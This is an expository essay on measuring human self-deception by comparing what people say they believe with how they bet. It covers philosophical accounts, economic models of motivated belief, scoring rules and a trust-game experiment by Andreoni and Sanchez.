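# Detecting self-deception by comparing stated beliefs with bets and actions

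## What self-deception is and why a bet might expose it

Self-deception means forming a belief, or sincerely professing one, because of a motive and against the evidence one has. Common examples are the husband who cannot see his wife's affair and the parents who are sure their child takes no drugs. Philosophers disagree about what goes on in a self-deceived person's mind. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure self-deception, and AI researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models. One way to measure it is to ask someone what she believes, offer her a bet on the same matter, and compare her answer with how she bets.

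An example shows why the answers might differ. A manager gives Dana 100 euros and asks her to pass half of it on to Luis, a colleague. Dana keeps all of it. When a friend asks about it, she says that Luis would have done the same. But she has worked with him for years and has seen him hand over money he could easily have kept. If she believes what she says, she has a self-serving belief, which is one that flatters its holder, excuses their conduct or helps them persuade others. Economists have made the same excuse available in trust games, which are laboratory games where one player can keep money that another has put at risk.

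At least four states of mind could lie behind Dana's remark:

- She may be lying. She thinks Luis would have shared, and says otherwise because it sounds better. This is a *misreport*, a statement that the speaker knows to be false.
- She may mean what she says while another, more accurate belief guides some of her choices. The following week she lends Luis 200 euros without a second thought. This is a *divided belief*.
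- She may have talked herself round completely, so that she would now lend Luis nothing. This is a *fully adopted belief*: it guides both what she says and what she does, and she holds no accurate belief beside it.
- She may have made an *honest error*. Somebody told her a convincing but false story about Luis, and she would have believed it just as readily had she passed the money on.

Now suppose Luis faced the same choice last month. Dana doesn't know what he did, but the manager has a record and offers her a bet on it. Her stated belief is what she says when asked directly. Her revealed belief is the one that best explains her bets or choices, given assumptions about what she wants. If she is lying, she should bet that Luis shared, whatever she told her friend. If her belief is divided, she may well do the same. If she has fully adopted the excuse, or is honestly mistaken about Luis,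 she will bet that he kept the money.

So when a person's statement and bet differ, we can't tell whether they are lying or have a divided belief, and when the two match, we can't tell whether they are thoroughly self-deceived or merely wrong. We need other comparisons to separate these cases. If Dana repeats her story on an anonymous form, lying looks less likely. If a bystander who kept no money has seen as much of Luis as Dana has and thinks far better of him, honest error looks less likely.

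### One belief or two

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether real self-deception involves a divided belief or a fully adopted one. The argument starts from a puzzle about the word "deception". Someone who deceives another person typically knows the truth and means to hide it. If Dana deceived herself in that way, she would have to believe both that Luis would have shared and that he would not, and carry out a plan to fool herself without noticing the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006, revised 2023) calls these the static and the dynamic paradox. A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible, but most have instead dropped part of the comparison with deceiving others.

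The philosopher Alfred Mele drops most of this account. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, gives four conditions that are together enough for a person to deceive herself in acquiring a belief. The belief is false, a motive biases how she treats the relevant data, that biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way rather than by a fluke, and her evidence better supports the opposite. These conditions require neither an intention to deceive nor a second, accurate belief. Dana need only dwell on the one lunch that Luis never paid her back for and forget the many honest dealings.

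Mele relies here on a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article warning that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the link less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, the heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced. When the article described only modest hazards, women found it equally convincing whether they consumed a lot of caffeine or a little. A wish to be healthy seems to have changed how the women who consumed a lot of caffeine read the warning. They probably didn't accept it first and then try to stop believing it.

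Robert Audi, replying to Mele in the same journal issue, objects that Mele's account leaves out a tension that distinguishes self-deception from ordinary false belief. On Audi's view, the self-deceiver sincerely avows one thing but at some level knows, or correctly believes, the opposite. She does not hold two contradictory beliefs, because sincerely avowing something falls short of believing it. Audi thinks that someone who tampers with her own evidence and ends up wholeheartedly convinced has caused her own deception but is not self-deceived.

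Other philosophers think the self-deceiver keeps the accurate belief but doesn't also believe the welcome thing. Tamar Gendler (2007), in *Self-Deception as Pretense*, holds that she makes believe that it is true, often while believing that it is false, and that this pretence feels like belief and drives action "in a wide range of circumstances". Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, summarises Eric Funkhouser's view as that she believes that she believes it. She is then mistaken about what she believes, though her beliefs about the world may be accurate.

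The case that self-deceived people hold a hidden accurate belief rests mostly on their acting in ways that don't match what they say. In one much-discussed example, a cancer specialist denies having cancer, yet draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters that hint at a departure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele answers that she would write the same letters if she only suspected she was ill, believing that she is well but also thinking there is a significant chance that she is not. That seems right as far as it goes, since people insure houses that they do not expect to burn down.

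Laboratory attempts to show that people can hold two conflicting beliefs at once have had similar problems. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices and found that some who wrongly denied hearing their own voice still showed the bodily reactions that usually go with recognising it, such as changes in the skin's electrical conductance. This was an early internal mismatch detector, a method for finding conflict between a statement and the speaker's internal state. Mele replies that the body may react at a lower threshold than belief requires. He also notes that another team got similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances, so people may have been reacting only to a familiar voice.

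George Quattrone and Amos Tversky looked at behaviour instead. They had people hold a forearm in cold water twice. Between the two trials, they told some that increased tolerance indicated a healthy heart, and others that decreased tolerance did. Many shifted in the healthy direction, and most denied having tried to. Quattrone and Tversky inferred that many of the deniers also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele points out that nothing in their behaviour requires this belief. Wanting a good result and believing that tolerance signals health would be enough to make someone keep their arm in the water.

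That reply has less force against a bet, because a bet's payoff depends on whether the disputed proposition is true. Dana gets her money only if she is right about Luis, whereas the cold-water participants got their reassuring sign whatever they believed about whether they were trying.

Actions that risk money are also hard for Audi's side to explain. Van Leeuwen describes a businesswoman with a plainly failing firm who takes out a loan because she expects profits soon. It is hard to see why she would borrow if she merely avowed that things were picking up. Porcher (2014), in *Is Self-Deception Pretense?*, makes a similar point against Gendler. Someone who daydreams about winning the lottery might browse property websites, but only someone who believes it puts down a deposit. Kevin Lynch (2012), in *On the “Tension” Inherent in Self-Deception*, defends Mele's approach by arguing that self-deceivers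 hold a real belief with more conviction than the evidence warrants. He treats a willingness to take risks on an assumption as a mark of authentic belief. By that standard, the businesswoman's loan is already a bet, and it matches what she says.

*A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025) criticises Mele's account on different grounds. On that account, a student who reads a classmate's refusals as playing hard to get is a clear case of self-deception. The paper objects that the student has misled himself by mistake, and that mistakes are not deception. It proposes that a person deceives herself only when the function of her behaviour is to mislead. If this is right, a bet cannot settle who is self-deceived, because it is evidence of what someone believes, not of what her reasoning was for. It can still show how much the belief influences her choices.

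### What each theory implies about Dana's bet

These philosophers wrote mainly about everyday conduct, so one has to infer what each would expect when the manager puts money on the table.

On Audi's account, the self-deceiver's avowal appears in what she says, while her accurate belief explains much of what she does. Dana should therefore go on saying that Luis would have kept the money, but bet that he shared it. Funkhouser's view leads to the same expectation, but if the manager asks "how sure are you?" and pays for accuracy, Dana may consult her opinion of her own beliefs and sincerely repeat the self-serving answer. The main reason to use a disguised bet, a paid choice that reveals a belief without being presented as a question about belief, is that it is more likely to draw on what she thinks about Luis.

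Gendler's view is harder to test. On this view, pretence guides action in a wide range of circumstances, so Dana might act on it when one euro is at stake and drop it when a hundred is. The definition doesn't specify how large the stake must be for her to drop it, so a single bet that matched her words would be only weak evidence against the view.

On Mele's view, Dana has one belief about Luis, and it guides both what she says and how she bets. She should therefore bet that he kept the money, perhaps cautiously if she also suspects that she is wrong. But a second part of Mele's theory complicates the test. *When Are We Self-Deceived?* (Mele 2012) adopts, with some reservations, a theory from psychology on which people need more evidence to accept a belief the more they would mind holding it falsely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a man who loves a certain chocolate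 and would hate to learn that exploited farmers produce it. As an ordinary customer, he loses little if he wrongly believes that they don't. If he took a job campaigning for fair trade, the same mistake would destroy his credibility, so he would become more sensitive to the evidence, even though his wish had not changed.

Money can do the same to Dana. If she hears about the bet before she has made up her mind about Luis, she may weigh his record more fairly and never form the self-serving belief. If she hears about it afterwards, she may reopen the question. In both cases she bets on Luis's honesty without having secretly believed in it all along, so an accurate bet after a self-serving statement is weaker evidence for a divided belief than it first appears. Asking her again after she bets helps. If her statement now matches the bet, she probably revised a single belief. If she has bet on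 Luis's honesty and still says that he would have kept the cash, either her belief is divided or she is lying.

### From Kant's ducats to Ramsey's odds

The idea that a wager tests conviction is older than these experiments. Immanuel Kant calls betting the usual touchstone for telling firm belief from mere persuasion, in a passage of the *Critique of Pure Reason* quoted in *Kant's wager?* (Merle, 2025). A man asserts something confidently until someone proposes a bet, and then it turns out that "he is persuaded enough for one ducat but not for ten." If asked to stake the happiness of his whole life, he would find that his belief does not extend that far. Kant concludes that this practical kind of belief comes in degrees, which vary with what is at stake.

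Merle reads the test as one-sided. If conviction implies a willingness to bet, a refusal shows that the conviction was missing, but an acceptance does not prove that it was there. Even the inference from refusal assumes that the person had no other reason to decline, such as a dislike of gambling. Kant also says that he would bet everything he had that at least one of the visible planets has inhabitants, if any experience could settle the matter. A bet needs an event that somebody can check. Dana's original claim was about what Luis *would have* done, which nobody can check, so the manager's record of what he did is needed.

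In Kant's example, the man asked to bet ten ducats notices for the first time that he might be wrong, so the bet changes his mind as well as testing it. This fits better with Mele's account, in which a person has a single belief that responds to the consequences of error, than with Audi's, in which the person knows the truth all along.

In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey said that the established way to measure a belief is to propose a bet and find the lowest odds the person will accept. Someone who will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth one euro if it rains believes to degree 0.3 that it will rain. Ramsey thought this method was sound in principle but inexact in practice, because an extra euro means less to the rich than to the poor, some people enjoy or dislike betting for its own sake, and the offer of a bet may itself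 change the person's opinion.

Ramsey's remedy was to measure values first and beliefs afterwards. Suppose Dana is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that gives her B if some event happens and C if it does not. Her degree of belief in the event is then (A − C) / (B − C), where each letter stands for how much she values that outcome, not a sum of money. Measuring belief in degrees also clears up an ambiguity in ordinary speech. Mele suggests that those who prefer degrees should read "she believes it" as a degree above 0.5. On that reading, Dana can say flatly that Luis would have kept the money while being only 60% sure, and a cautious bet would be consistent with her words. Finding a real gap between her words and her bet therefore requires a number for the belief she states as well as for the belief her bet implies.

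### How to pay for a probability

Simply asking for a percentage gives Dana no reason to be careful or honest. An accuracy incentive is meant to supply one by paying more for a more accurate reported belief. The standard tool is a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment based on the report and the outcome. The best known is the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts.

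Dana reports a chance r, written as a fraction, that Luis shared. With a top prize of 10 euros, the rule pays her 10 × [1 − (1 − r)²] if he shared and 10 × [1 − r²] if he did not. If she believes the chance is p, reporting r instead costs her 10 × (p − r)² euros on average. This cost is zero only when r equals p, so a person who wants the most money on average does best by reporting what she believes.

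The incentive is weak, though. Suppose Dana believes 50% but reports 30%. She gets 5.10 euros if Luis shared and 9.10 if he did not, an average of 7.10. Reporting 50% would have earned her 7.50 either way. If she would pay 40 cents to avoid admitting that Luis is more generous than she is, she will still report 30%. Someone who dislikes risk also has a reason to report a number closer to 50%, where the payment is certain.

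The matching-probability method avoids this problem with risk by comparing two chances of the same prize. Dana chooses between 10 euros if the record shows that Luis shared and 10 euros from a lottery with a known chance of winning. The researcher varies that chance until she is indifferent. Because the prize is the same on both sides, how much she values 10 euros does not affect her choice, and on the standard theory of rational choice, neither does her attitude to risk. The lottery's chance of winning when she is indifferent therefore equals the chance she assigns to Luis having shared.

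To give the choice real consequences, the researcher can ask for her switching point x and then draw a random number between 0 and 100. If the number is above x, she plays a lottery with that percentage chance of winning. If it is below x, her prize depends on Luis. She cannot gain by misstating x, because an x that is too high sometimes leaves her relying on Luis when the lottery offered better odds, and one that is too low sometimes gives her a lottery with worse odds than the bet on Luis.

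Suppose that Dana, asked directly, says there is a 30% chance that Luis shared. When given choices between a bet on Luis and a lottery, she prefers the bet if the lottery's chance of paying is below 50%, and the lottery if it is above. Her stated belief is 30% and her revealed belief is 50%, a gap of 20 points in the direction that excuses her. If she had switched at 30% instead, she would have reduced her chance of winning by an average of 10 percentage points in the one draw in five that falls between 30% and 50%. Her expected loss would have been a 2% chance of the prize, or 20 cents, which is even less than under the quadratic rule. Any power the method has over self-serving answers therefore comes less from the size of the penalty than from the form of the task, which asks Dana to choose between two prizes rather than to judge Luis.

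The gap may also understate the distortion. Suppose colleagues who know Luis as well as Dana does, but who kept no money, put the chance that he shared at 70%. Dana's bet is then 20 points below their estimate, and her statement is 20 points below her bet. If only the motive separates her from her colleagues, the first 20 points are a distortion she believes enough to bet money on, so comparing her statement with her bet would miss it.

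## Models that predict when a self-serving belief will reach a bet

Dana's stated estimate for Luis was 40 points below her colleagues' estimate of 70%, but her bet reflected only half of that distortion. A theory of self-deception should explain why some of the distortion reached her bet and the rest did not. Some economists treat a self-serving belief as something a person accepts worse decisions in order to hold. Others think people's statements serve partly as evidence to themselves. Evolutionary theorists start from the advantage of believing a lie that one wants to tell. These theories lead to different predictions about which bets a distorted belief will influence and what happens when the prize grows.

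### Weighing comfort against the cost of error

Bénabou and Tirole (2016) argue in *Mindful Economics* that people hold some beliefs partly because they value having them, and that they trade accuracy against desirability, usually without noticing. They may value a belief because it is pleasant to think well of themselves or their future, or because confidence helps them persevere. But acting on a false belief sometimes harms them, so beliefs should be most distorted where mistakes do the believer little harm. Voting is the usual example, because one vote almost never changes the result.

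Let d be the distortion in Dana's belief, meaning its distance from what her evidence supports, so that d = 0.2 is 20 percentage points. Suppose the distortion brings her a benefit of a·d and a harm of (s/2)·d², where s measures how much depends on her being right. The net benefit is greatest when a little more distortion would add as much harm as benefit. This happens when a = s·d, so the best distortion is d = a/s.

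The matching-probability method imposes the squared cost. A switching point that is wrong by d costs her, on average, half the prize times d². For such a bet, s is the prize in euros.

Suppose a is 2 euros, so that each percentage point of distortion is worth 2 cents to Dana. If she forms her belief knowing that a 10-euro prize depends on it, she distorts it by 2/10, or 20 points, and bets as if there were a 50% chance that Luis shared. If she knows that the prize is 100 euros, she distorts it by only 2 points and bets at 68%. With the 10-euro prize, the first point of distortion costs her 0.05 cents and the 20th costs 1.95 cents, but the 21st would cost 2.05 cents, which is more than the 2 cents it is worth to her.

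Brunnermeier and Parker, in *Optimal Expectations* (2005), derive the same pattern for a much wider class of decisions. An optimistic bias typically makes the future feel better in proportion to its size, while the loss from worse decisions is negligible as long as the bias is small. Higher stakes should therefore shrink a self-serving belief without quite removing it.

In this model, Dana's distorted belief also guides her actions. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that nobody can enjoy the thought of being rich tomorrow while saving as if she will be poor, an assumption their lecture slides call "No split personality". The model therefore describes a fully adopted belief, so disguising the bet should not change the belief. It can explain the 20-point gap between Dana's bet and her colleagues' estimate, but not the 20-point gap between her statement and her bet, unless she changed her mind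 between the two or knowingly misstated her belief.

"Stakes" can mean two things, with opposite effects. A larger penalty for error increases s and reduces the distortion, but giving someone more to hope for increases a, which makes the distortion worse. Bénabou and Tirole use the example of a person who owns something she can't easily sell, such as a house. The more she has invested in it, the stronger her reason to explain away signs that prices will fall. A bet can have the same effect, because Dana has a reason to think Luis honest once she has put money on his honesty.

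Brunnermeier and Parker give an example in which this happens to a whole market. All the investors are alike and have the same information about an asset that has a 75% chance of doing well. If their beliefs were accurate, none of them would trade it. In the model, 78% of them come to believe that the chance is 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% come to believe that it is 38% and bet against it. An observer could correctly infer these beliefs from the trades, but would be wrong to assume that the investors would have held them without the market.

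### When the stakes arrive late

The result d = a/s depends on the assumption that Dana knows the stakes when she forms her belief. Brunnermeier and Parker make the same assumption: in their framework, a person's beliefs form once, at the start, in light of every decision that will depend on them. Suppose instead that Dana forms her belief about Luis when only 10 euros depend on it, and the manager then surprises her with a prize of 100. If she can't revise her belief, the distortion stays at 20 points. It now costs her 2 euros on average and gives her comfort worth 40 cents. Had she known about the prize beforehand, the distortion would have been 2 points, at an average cost of 2 cents. So a belief that doesn't change when the prize is larger may still be self-serving, because the person may have formed it before learning about the prize.

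An older model by the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens follows a similar sequence. In Brunnermeier and Parker's summary, workers judge an industry's dangers accurately when they choose it, later convince themselves that the dangers are smaller, and may then fail to invest in safety equipment.

Whether Dana can revise her belief depends on how she remembers the evidence. In Bénabou and Tirole's framework, a person first receives good or bad news and may remember it faithfully, remember it as milder than it was, or forget it. She then acts on what she remembers, and only afterwards learns the truth. If Dana has forgotten Luis's honest dealings, another 90 euros will not help her remember them. She may know that she tends to forget such things and adjust her belief, but she has to guess by how much.

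An experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe supports this. Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the file of a lawsuit over a traffic accident, assigned them to opposite sides, and paid them for accurately predicting the judge's ruling. The two sides' predictions were very different when people learned their side before reading the file, but differed far less when they learned it afterwards. Paying for accuracy evidently did not undo the effect of reading the file as a partisan.

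The economist Bryan Caplan thinks people reopen questions more easily than this. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he argues that by default people believe whatever makes them feel best, but become more critical when a mistake would be expensive. In his example, someone declares that poverty in poor countries is sure to get worse over the next decade, then hesitates when a listener asks for a bet at ten-to-one odds. Caplan doubts that most such speakers were lying. He thinks they believed what they said until the offer made them examine it, and then changed their minds, "whether or not they retract their words". This weakens the method of asking Dana again after she has bet, because if she has changed her mind but is too proud to say so, she will look just like someone with a divided belief.

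Caplan also describes economics students who get angry when told that pushing up wages increases unemployment, yet ask for modest salaries when they apply for jobs. In Caplan's view, the anger shows that they weren't just pretending to disagree. But if they become just as angry again after applying, they must have kept the accurate view somewhere, which makes them hard to distinguish from people with a divided belief. Small disguised bets might separate the two. People who reconsider only when the stakes are high should still follow the comfortable belief when betting a few cents, while someone with a divided belief may bet accurately even then.

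Choices made when the stakes are large can also fail to show whether a stated belief is sincere. Stalin supported Trofim Lysenko's campaign against genetics, which damaged Soviet farming, but cancelled a conference meant to start a similar campaign against modern physics after the head of the atomic project warned that rejecting relativity and quantum mechanics would mean rejecting the bomb. Caplan thinks Stalin was a fairly sincere Marxist who became more objective when dogma threatened his power, but allows that he may have privately scoffed at it all along, which would fit the same choices.

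### Learning what one believes from one's own words

Models of self-signalling allow a person's words and bets to differ at the same moment. Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, start from the idea that people are unsure what they are like and find out partly by watching what they do. A man who takes a drink before noon gets evidence that he has a drinking problem, and may refuse the drink to avoid that evidence. His choice therefore has two kinds of value: what it brings about, and what it tells him about himself. In symbols,

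total value = value of the outcome + λ × (improvement in self-image),

where λ is the weight he gives to the news. A small act can carry as much news as a large one. Someone who takes a dollar from the collection plate when nobody is looking learns that he is a thief just as surely as if he had taken the whole plate.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, extend this from character to belief. They describe a doctoral student who had nothing to show for about six years' work but announced at a party that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend laughed and said she never would, she threw her sherry in his face. She may have believed what she said, with such announcements taking the place of real progress. Or she may have known very well that she wasn't on track to finish, felt compelled to say otherwise, and resented being made to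 face it.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec distinguish three levels of belief. Deep belief guides a person's words and actions, but she can't inspect it. Stated belief is what she says, and experienced belief is what she feels to be true after saying it. One mental mechanism selects her words and actions, and another infers her beliefs from those words and actions alone. A person attempts to deceive herself when her statement departs from her deep belief, and succeeds to the extent that her experienced belief agrees with the statement.

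Their equations carry over to Dana. Let q be her deep belief that Luis kept the money. It is worth h euros to her that he did, because her own conduct then looks ordinary. The manager asks her whether Luis kept it and pays her c euros for a correct answer. Saying "kept" rather than "shared" changes her expected payment by c(2q − 1), which is a loss whenever q is below a half. It also changes what she will conclude about her own belief. She says "kept" if

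c(2q − 1) + λh[E(q | kept) − E(q | shared)] > 0,

where E(q | kept) is her estimate of q after she has heard herself say "kept", and E(q | shared) is her estimate after "shared".

In what Mijović-Prelec and Prelec call the face-value mode, Dana finds her own statements fully credible. She assumes she would say "kept" only if q were above 50%. Suppose c and h are both 2 euros, λ is 1, and every value of q seems equally likely to her before she speaks. Saying "kept" then leaves her with an estimate of 75%, and saying "shared" leaves her with 25%. The difference is worth 1 euro to her, so she says "kept" whenever q is above 25%. If her deep belief agrees with her colleagues, q is 30%. She therefore says Luis kept the money, comes away feeling 75% sure of it, and has a divided belief.

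In the rational mode, she knows that she tends to say comforting things, and discounts them. She keeps saying them even though they no longer give her much comfort, because she discounts the two answers unequally. "He kept it" becomes weak evidence because she would have said it anyway, while "He shared it" remains strong evidence because she had every reason not to say it.

In the extreme case, Dana always says "kept", even when q is zero. Her words then tell her nothing, and her estimate of q stays at 50%. If she ever said "shared", she would take it as proof, and her estimate would fall to zero. An honest answer would earn her c and cost her half of λh, so she keeps up the excuse as long as λ > 2c/h. With h at 10 euros and c at 2, any λ above 0.4 is enough. If the manager raises c to 5 euros, λ has to exceed 1. (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec simplify by assuming that either answer is equally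 reassuring about its own correctness. Without that assumption the threshold is 2c/(h − c), which also rises with c and falls with h.)

Prelec and Bodner compare this state to compulsive hand-washing, where failing to wash would convince the person that her hands are dirty, even though washing doesn't convince her that they are clean. It is doubtful whether this counts as self-deception, because Dana is not persuaded of anything. Her statement is closer to a misreport she makes to herself. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec acknowledge that their equations would apply equally to one person deceiving another. They expect self-deception to differ from deceiving others in how confident people feel after a self-serving answer, and they measured this confidence in an experiment that also varied the payments.

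If Dana openly bets on Luis, the bet is one more statement that she hears herself make. The prize takes the place of c, and her excuse will influence the bet when the prize is small compared with λh. If the bet is disguised and she doesn't connect the choice with her opinion of Luis, she should learn nothing about that opinion from it. The two estimates in the brackets are then equal, and only her deep belief matters. Disguise should therefore make a large difference in this model, but it makes none in the trade-off model.

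In the self-signalling model, Dana weighs the payment when she answers, so a large prize should make her answer more accurate even if the manager announces it at the last minute. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, a prize announced that late would not make her answer more accurate.

The model also suggests a problem with paying people for only one of their answers, chosen at random, as researchers often do to save money. Prelec and Bodner point out that when the practical consequences of a choice become distant or unlikely, its value as news counts for relatively more. In Bodner's experiments, people promised donations they would have to make only if called upon. Those who thought they weren't altruistic enough were relatively more generous when the call was unlikely. If Dana gives twenty answers and the manager pays for one at random, each is worth a twentieth as much to her. λ then has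 to reach only 0.02, rather than 0.4, for her to always keep up the excuse.

The weakest part of the theory is deep belief, because nobody can observe it directly. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec defend it with Quattrone and Tversky's cold-water experiment, which Mele thought could be explained without a hidden belief. They reply that whatever shifted people's tolerance of the cold must have registered both the natural level and the shifted one. That seems right, but registering a fact may not amount to believing it, as with the bodily reactions to recorded voices.

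### Believing a lie in order to tell it better

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in the 1970s that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive each other. If deceiving others is useful, so is being able to spot deception. Deceivers who don't know they are deceiving then have an advantage, because they have no conscious lie to hide. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) develop this idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, arguing that someone who believes what she says avoids both the cues that might give away a deliberate lie and the mental effort that lying usually takes.

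One can treat self-deception that helps persuade others as a special case of the trade-off model, in which the benefit of the distortion comes from other people's reactions. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) does something similar, listing persuading others as one source of the value of a self-image, alongside self-esteem, pleasant expectations and motivation. But the wish to persuade, unlike the wish for comfort, can give someone a reason to believe something unpleasant. A woman suing over an injury would feel better if she thought it was healing well, but would be more convincing in court if she thought it was getting worse.

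The advantage may not require full belief. Dana only has to be sincere while she is talking to avoid signs that a listener could pick up, such as hesitation or strain. If she also kept an accurate belief out of awareness, she would convince the manager without basing her own choices on the false one. Von Hippel and Trivers consider the levels of consciousness at which the self can be deceived, so their account allows for this possibility.

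To illustrate what full belief could add with invented figures, suppose Dana gains 50 euros if she convinces the manager that Luis is selfish, but has a 30% chance of being caught and getting nothing if she knowingly lies. Lying is then worth 35 euros on average. If she believes the story completely, she gets the full 50, but a distortion of 40 points costs her 8 euros in later dealings with Luis where s is 100 euros, which leaves her with 42. A divided belief would give her all 50, as long as nobody notices how she acts. But the manager might see her lend Luis money and conclude that she doesn't really think he is selfish, in which case she could get nothing. If the chance of this exceeds 16%, she does better by believing her story completely.

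On this reasoning, people should fully adopt a useful falsehood when those they want to persuade can see their actions as well as hear their claims. When their choices are private, a divided belief would serve them better, provided that human minds can manage it. Von Hippel and Trivers's argument alone therefore doesn't predict how people will bet when the bet is private and disguised. It more firmly predicts that self-serving beliefs should appear when people can gain by persuading someone who might see through a lie. Experimenters have tested this prediction by giving people a position to argue for and then paying them for accurate beliefs.

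The theories also differ over how a self-deceived person should react to doubt. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec note that Trivers has in mind people untroubled by their ignorance of their own motives. In the self-signalling model, people worry about what they might find out, so they need reassurance. The student who threw her sherry fits the self-signalling model better. If she had fully believed her own story, the joke might have puzzled or annoyed her, but she would have had less reason to find it unbearable.

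### What each state of mind predicts for bets

An anonymous questionnaire helps distinguish a misreport from a divided belief, because someone who makes a statement to reassure herself still has a reason to make it when nobody else can identify her. Bénabou and Henkel report that concern for self-image influences private decisions and even answers to anonymous surveys. If someone still gives a self-serving answer anonymously, that points towards a divided belief, at least if she trusts the promise of anonymity.

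Advance notice of a large prize should reduce a fully adopted distortion. But it might also reduce an honest error by making people think harder, so it can't replace a comparison with people who have no motive to distort. In the table, a costly action is one that leaves the person worse off if her belief is wrong, such as lending money to someone she has called selfish.

| State of mind | Disguised bet | Higher stakes | Costly action |
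|---|---|---|---|
| Misreport | Follows the accurate belief, whatever the stake | Direct answers become honest once the payment exceeds what the lie is worth; disguised bets stay accurate | Follows the accurate belief, unless acting on it in public would expose the lie |
| Divided belief | Follows the accurate belief, provided that the person does not see the choice as an admission | Direct answers and open bets become more accurate, even if the stakes come late; disguised bets change little | Often follows the accurate belief, but may follow the avowed one where acting otherwise would feel like an admission |
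| Fully adopted belief | Follows the distorted belief and matches the statement | Statement and bet both become more accurate if the person knows the stakes before forming the belief; late stakes change nothing unless she can reopen the question | Follows the distorted belief, and the person bears the cost |

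## Experiments that compare an unpaid statement with a disguised bet

Andreoni and Sanchez (2014), in *Do Beliefs Justify Actions or Do Actions Justify Beliefs?*, put 82 students at the University of California, San Diego, in a position much like Dana's. The students first had a chance to treat a partner selfishly. They then said what they thought the partner had done, and finally made a choice that was in effect a bet on it. In the published version, *Fooling Myself or Fooling Observers?* (2020), they conclude that selfish players who understood the game lied about their partners and bet on what they really believed. Other researchers have since used the method or tested parts of the argument, with mixed results. The original data also support the conclusion less well than they first seem to.

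### A trust game with two measures of belief

The students played in pairs. The first mover had $10 and sent the second mover either all of it or $2. The experimenters tripled the transfer, so the second mover received $30 or $6, and then returned either half of it or a sixth. Each of the 41 second movers decided in advance how much to return for each amount. If Luis sends everything and Dana keeps $25 of the $30, she has treated him badly, but she looks better if she expected him to send only $2.

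Each player filled in six decision sheets, one of which would count. Each sheet gave a different chance (0, 5, 20, 40, 60 or 100%) that the experimenters would override the first mover and force a $10 transfer. Second movers knew this chance but could not tell whether a particular $10 transfer was forced. Second movers became less generous as forcing became more likely. With no chance of forcing, 32% chose to return half of a $30 transfer, compared with 12% when the chance was 60%.

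After collecting the sheets, the experimenters asked each second mover how likely it was that the first mover had freely marked $10, and paid nothing for accuracy. They then handed out a "Payment Option Form" for each sheet. In every row, the second mover chose between taking the outcome of the game and playing a lottery for the same two prizes. The lottery's chance of paying the high prize was 100% in the first row and fell by 5 percentage points with each row after that. A second mover who thinks the first mover probably sent $10 should switch from the lottery to the game in an early row.

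This is the matching-probability method presented as a question about payment, which makes it a disguised bet. In informal conversations afterwards, the students didn't seem to have realised that the form measured their beliefs. Andreoni and Sanchez add that any student who had realised this would have tried to match their earlier statement, which would have narrowed the gap.

They also stress that the students' whole payment depended on these forms. But distorting a choice cost little. A selfish second mover stood to make $25 if $10 arrived and $5 if it did not. If one row drawn at random decided the payment, as is usual with such lists, switching 15 points too late cost about 23 cents on average. Only one form in six counted, so the expected cost per form was less than 4 cents.

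The second movers' bets implied a chance about 20 points higher than the one they had stated, and the gap was statistically significant on every sheet. Andreoni and Sanchez then classified the players in two ways. They called the 23 who returned only a sixth of the $30 on every sheet selfish, and the other 18 cooperative, or generous. They also called 23 of the 41 players sophisticated because they gave up the lottery in the first or second row when a $10 transfer was certain, as anyone who understood the game should have done.

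The fifteen players who were both selfish and sophisticated had the widest gap between stated beliefs and bets on five of the six sheets. When the chance of forcing was 60%, for example, they stated 19% but their bets implied 60%. With no forcing, they stated 16% and their bets implied 31%, while 39% of first movers sent the $10.

Andreoni and Sanchez interpret such figures by comparing each person's statement with her bet. If the two agree but are both wrong about the partner, she has persuaded herself, and her self-image matters most to her. If they differ and the bet is closer to the truth, she is promoting a belief she knows is false to whoever is watching. By this rule, the 15 players were telling an ordinary lie.

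### How forced transfers widen the gap

The statements and the bets were about different events. Second movers stated how likely it was that the first mover had *freely* marked $10, but the game paid the high prize whenever $10 arrived, forced or not. If f is the chance of a forced transfer and b is a second mover's belief that the first mover freely chose $10, she should bet as if the chance were

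f + (1 − f) × b.

When f is 40%, someone who puts b at 20% should therefore bet as if the chance were 52%, a gap of 32 points without any dishonesty. The table shows the formula's results for the average answers of the 15 sophisticated selfish players.

| Chance of a forced transfer | Stated chance of a free $10 | Bet that the statement implies | Actual bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 16% | 31% |
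| 5% | 15% | 19% | 37% |
| 20% | 17% | 34% | 40% |
| 40% | 20% | 52% | 48% |
| 60% | 19% | 68% | 60% |
| 100% | 57% | 100% | 99% |

These players bet well above what their statements implied when forcing was unlikely, and slightly below it when the chance of forcing was 40% or 60%. Taken literally, their bet at 60% means they thought almost no first mover would send $10 freely, which is more pessimistic than what they had said.

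Andreoni and Sanchez don't make this adjustment. They compare the bets directly with the statements and with the share of first movers who freely chose $10. At 100%, this comparison makes the sophisticated players appear to overestimate their partners by more than 40 points, when they had only noticed that the $10 was certain.

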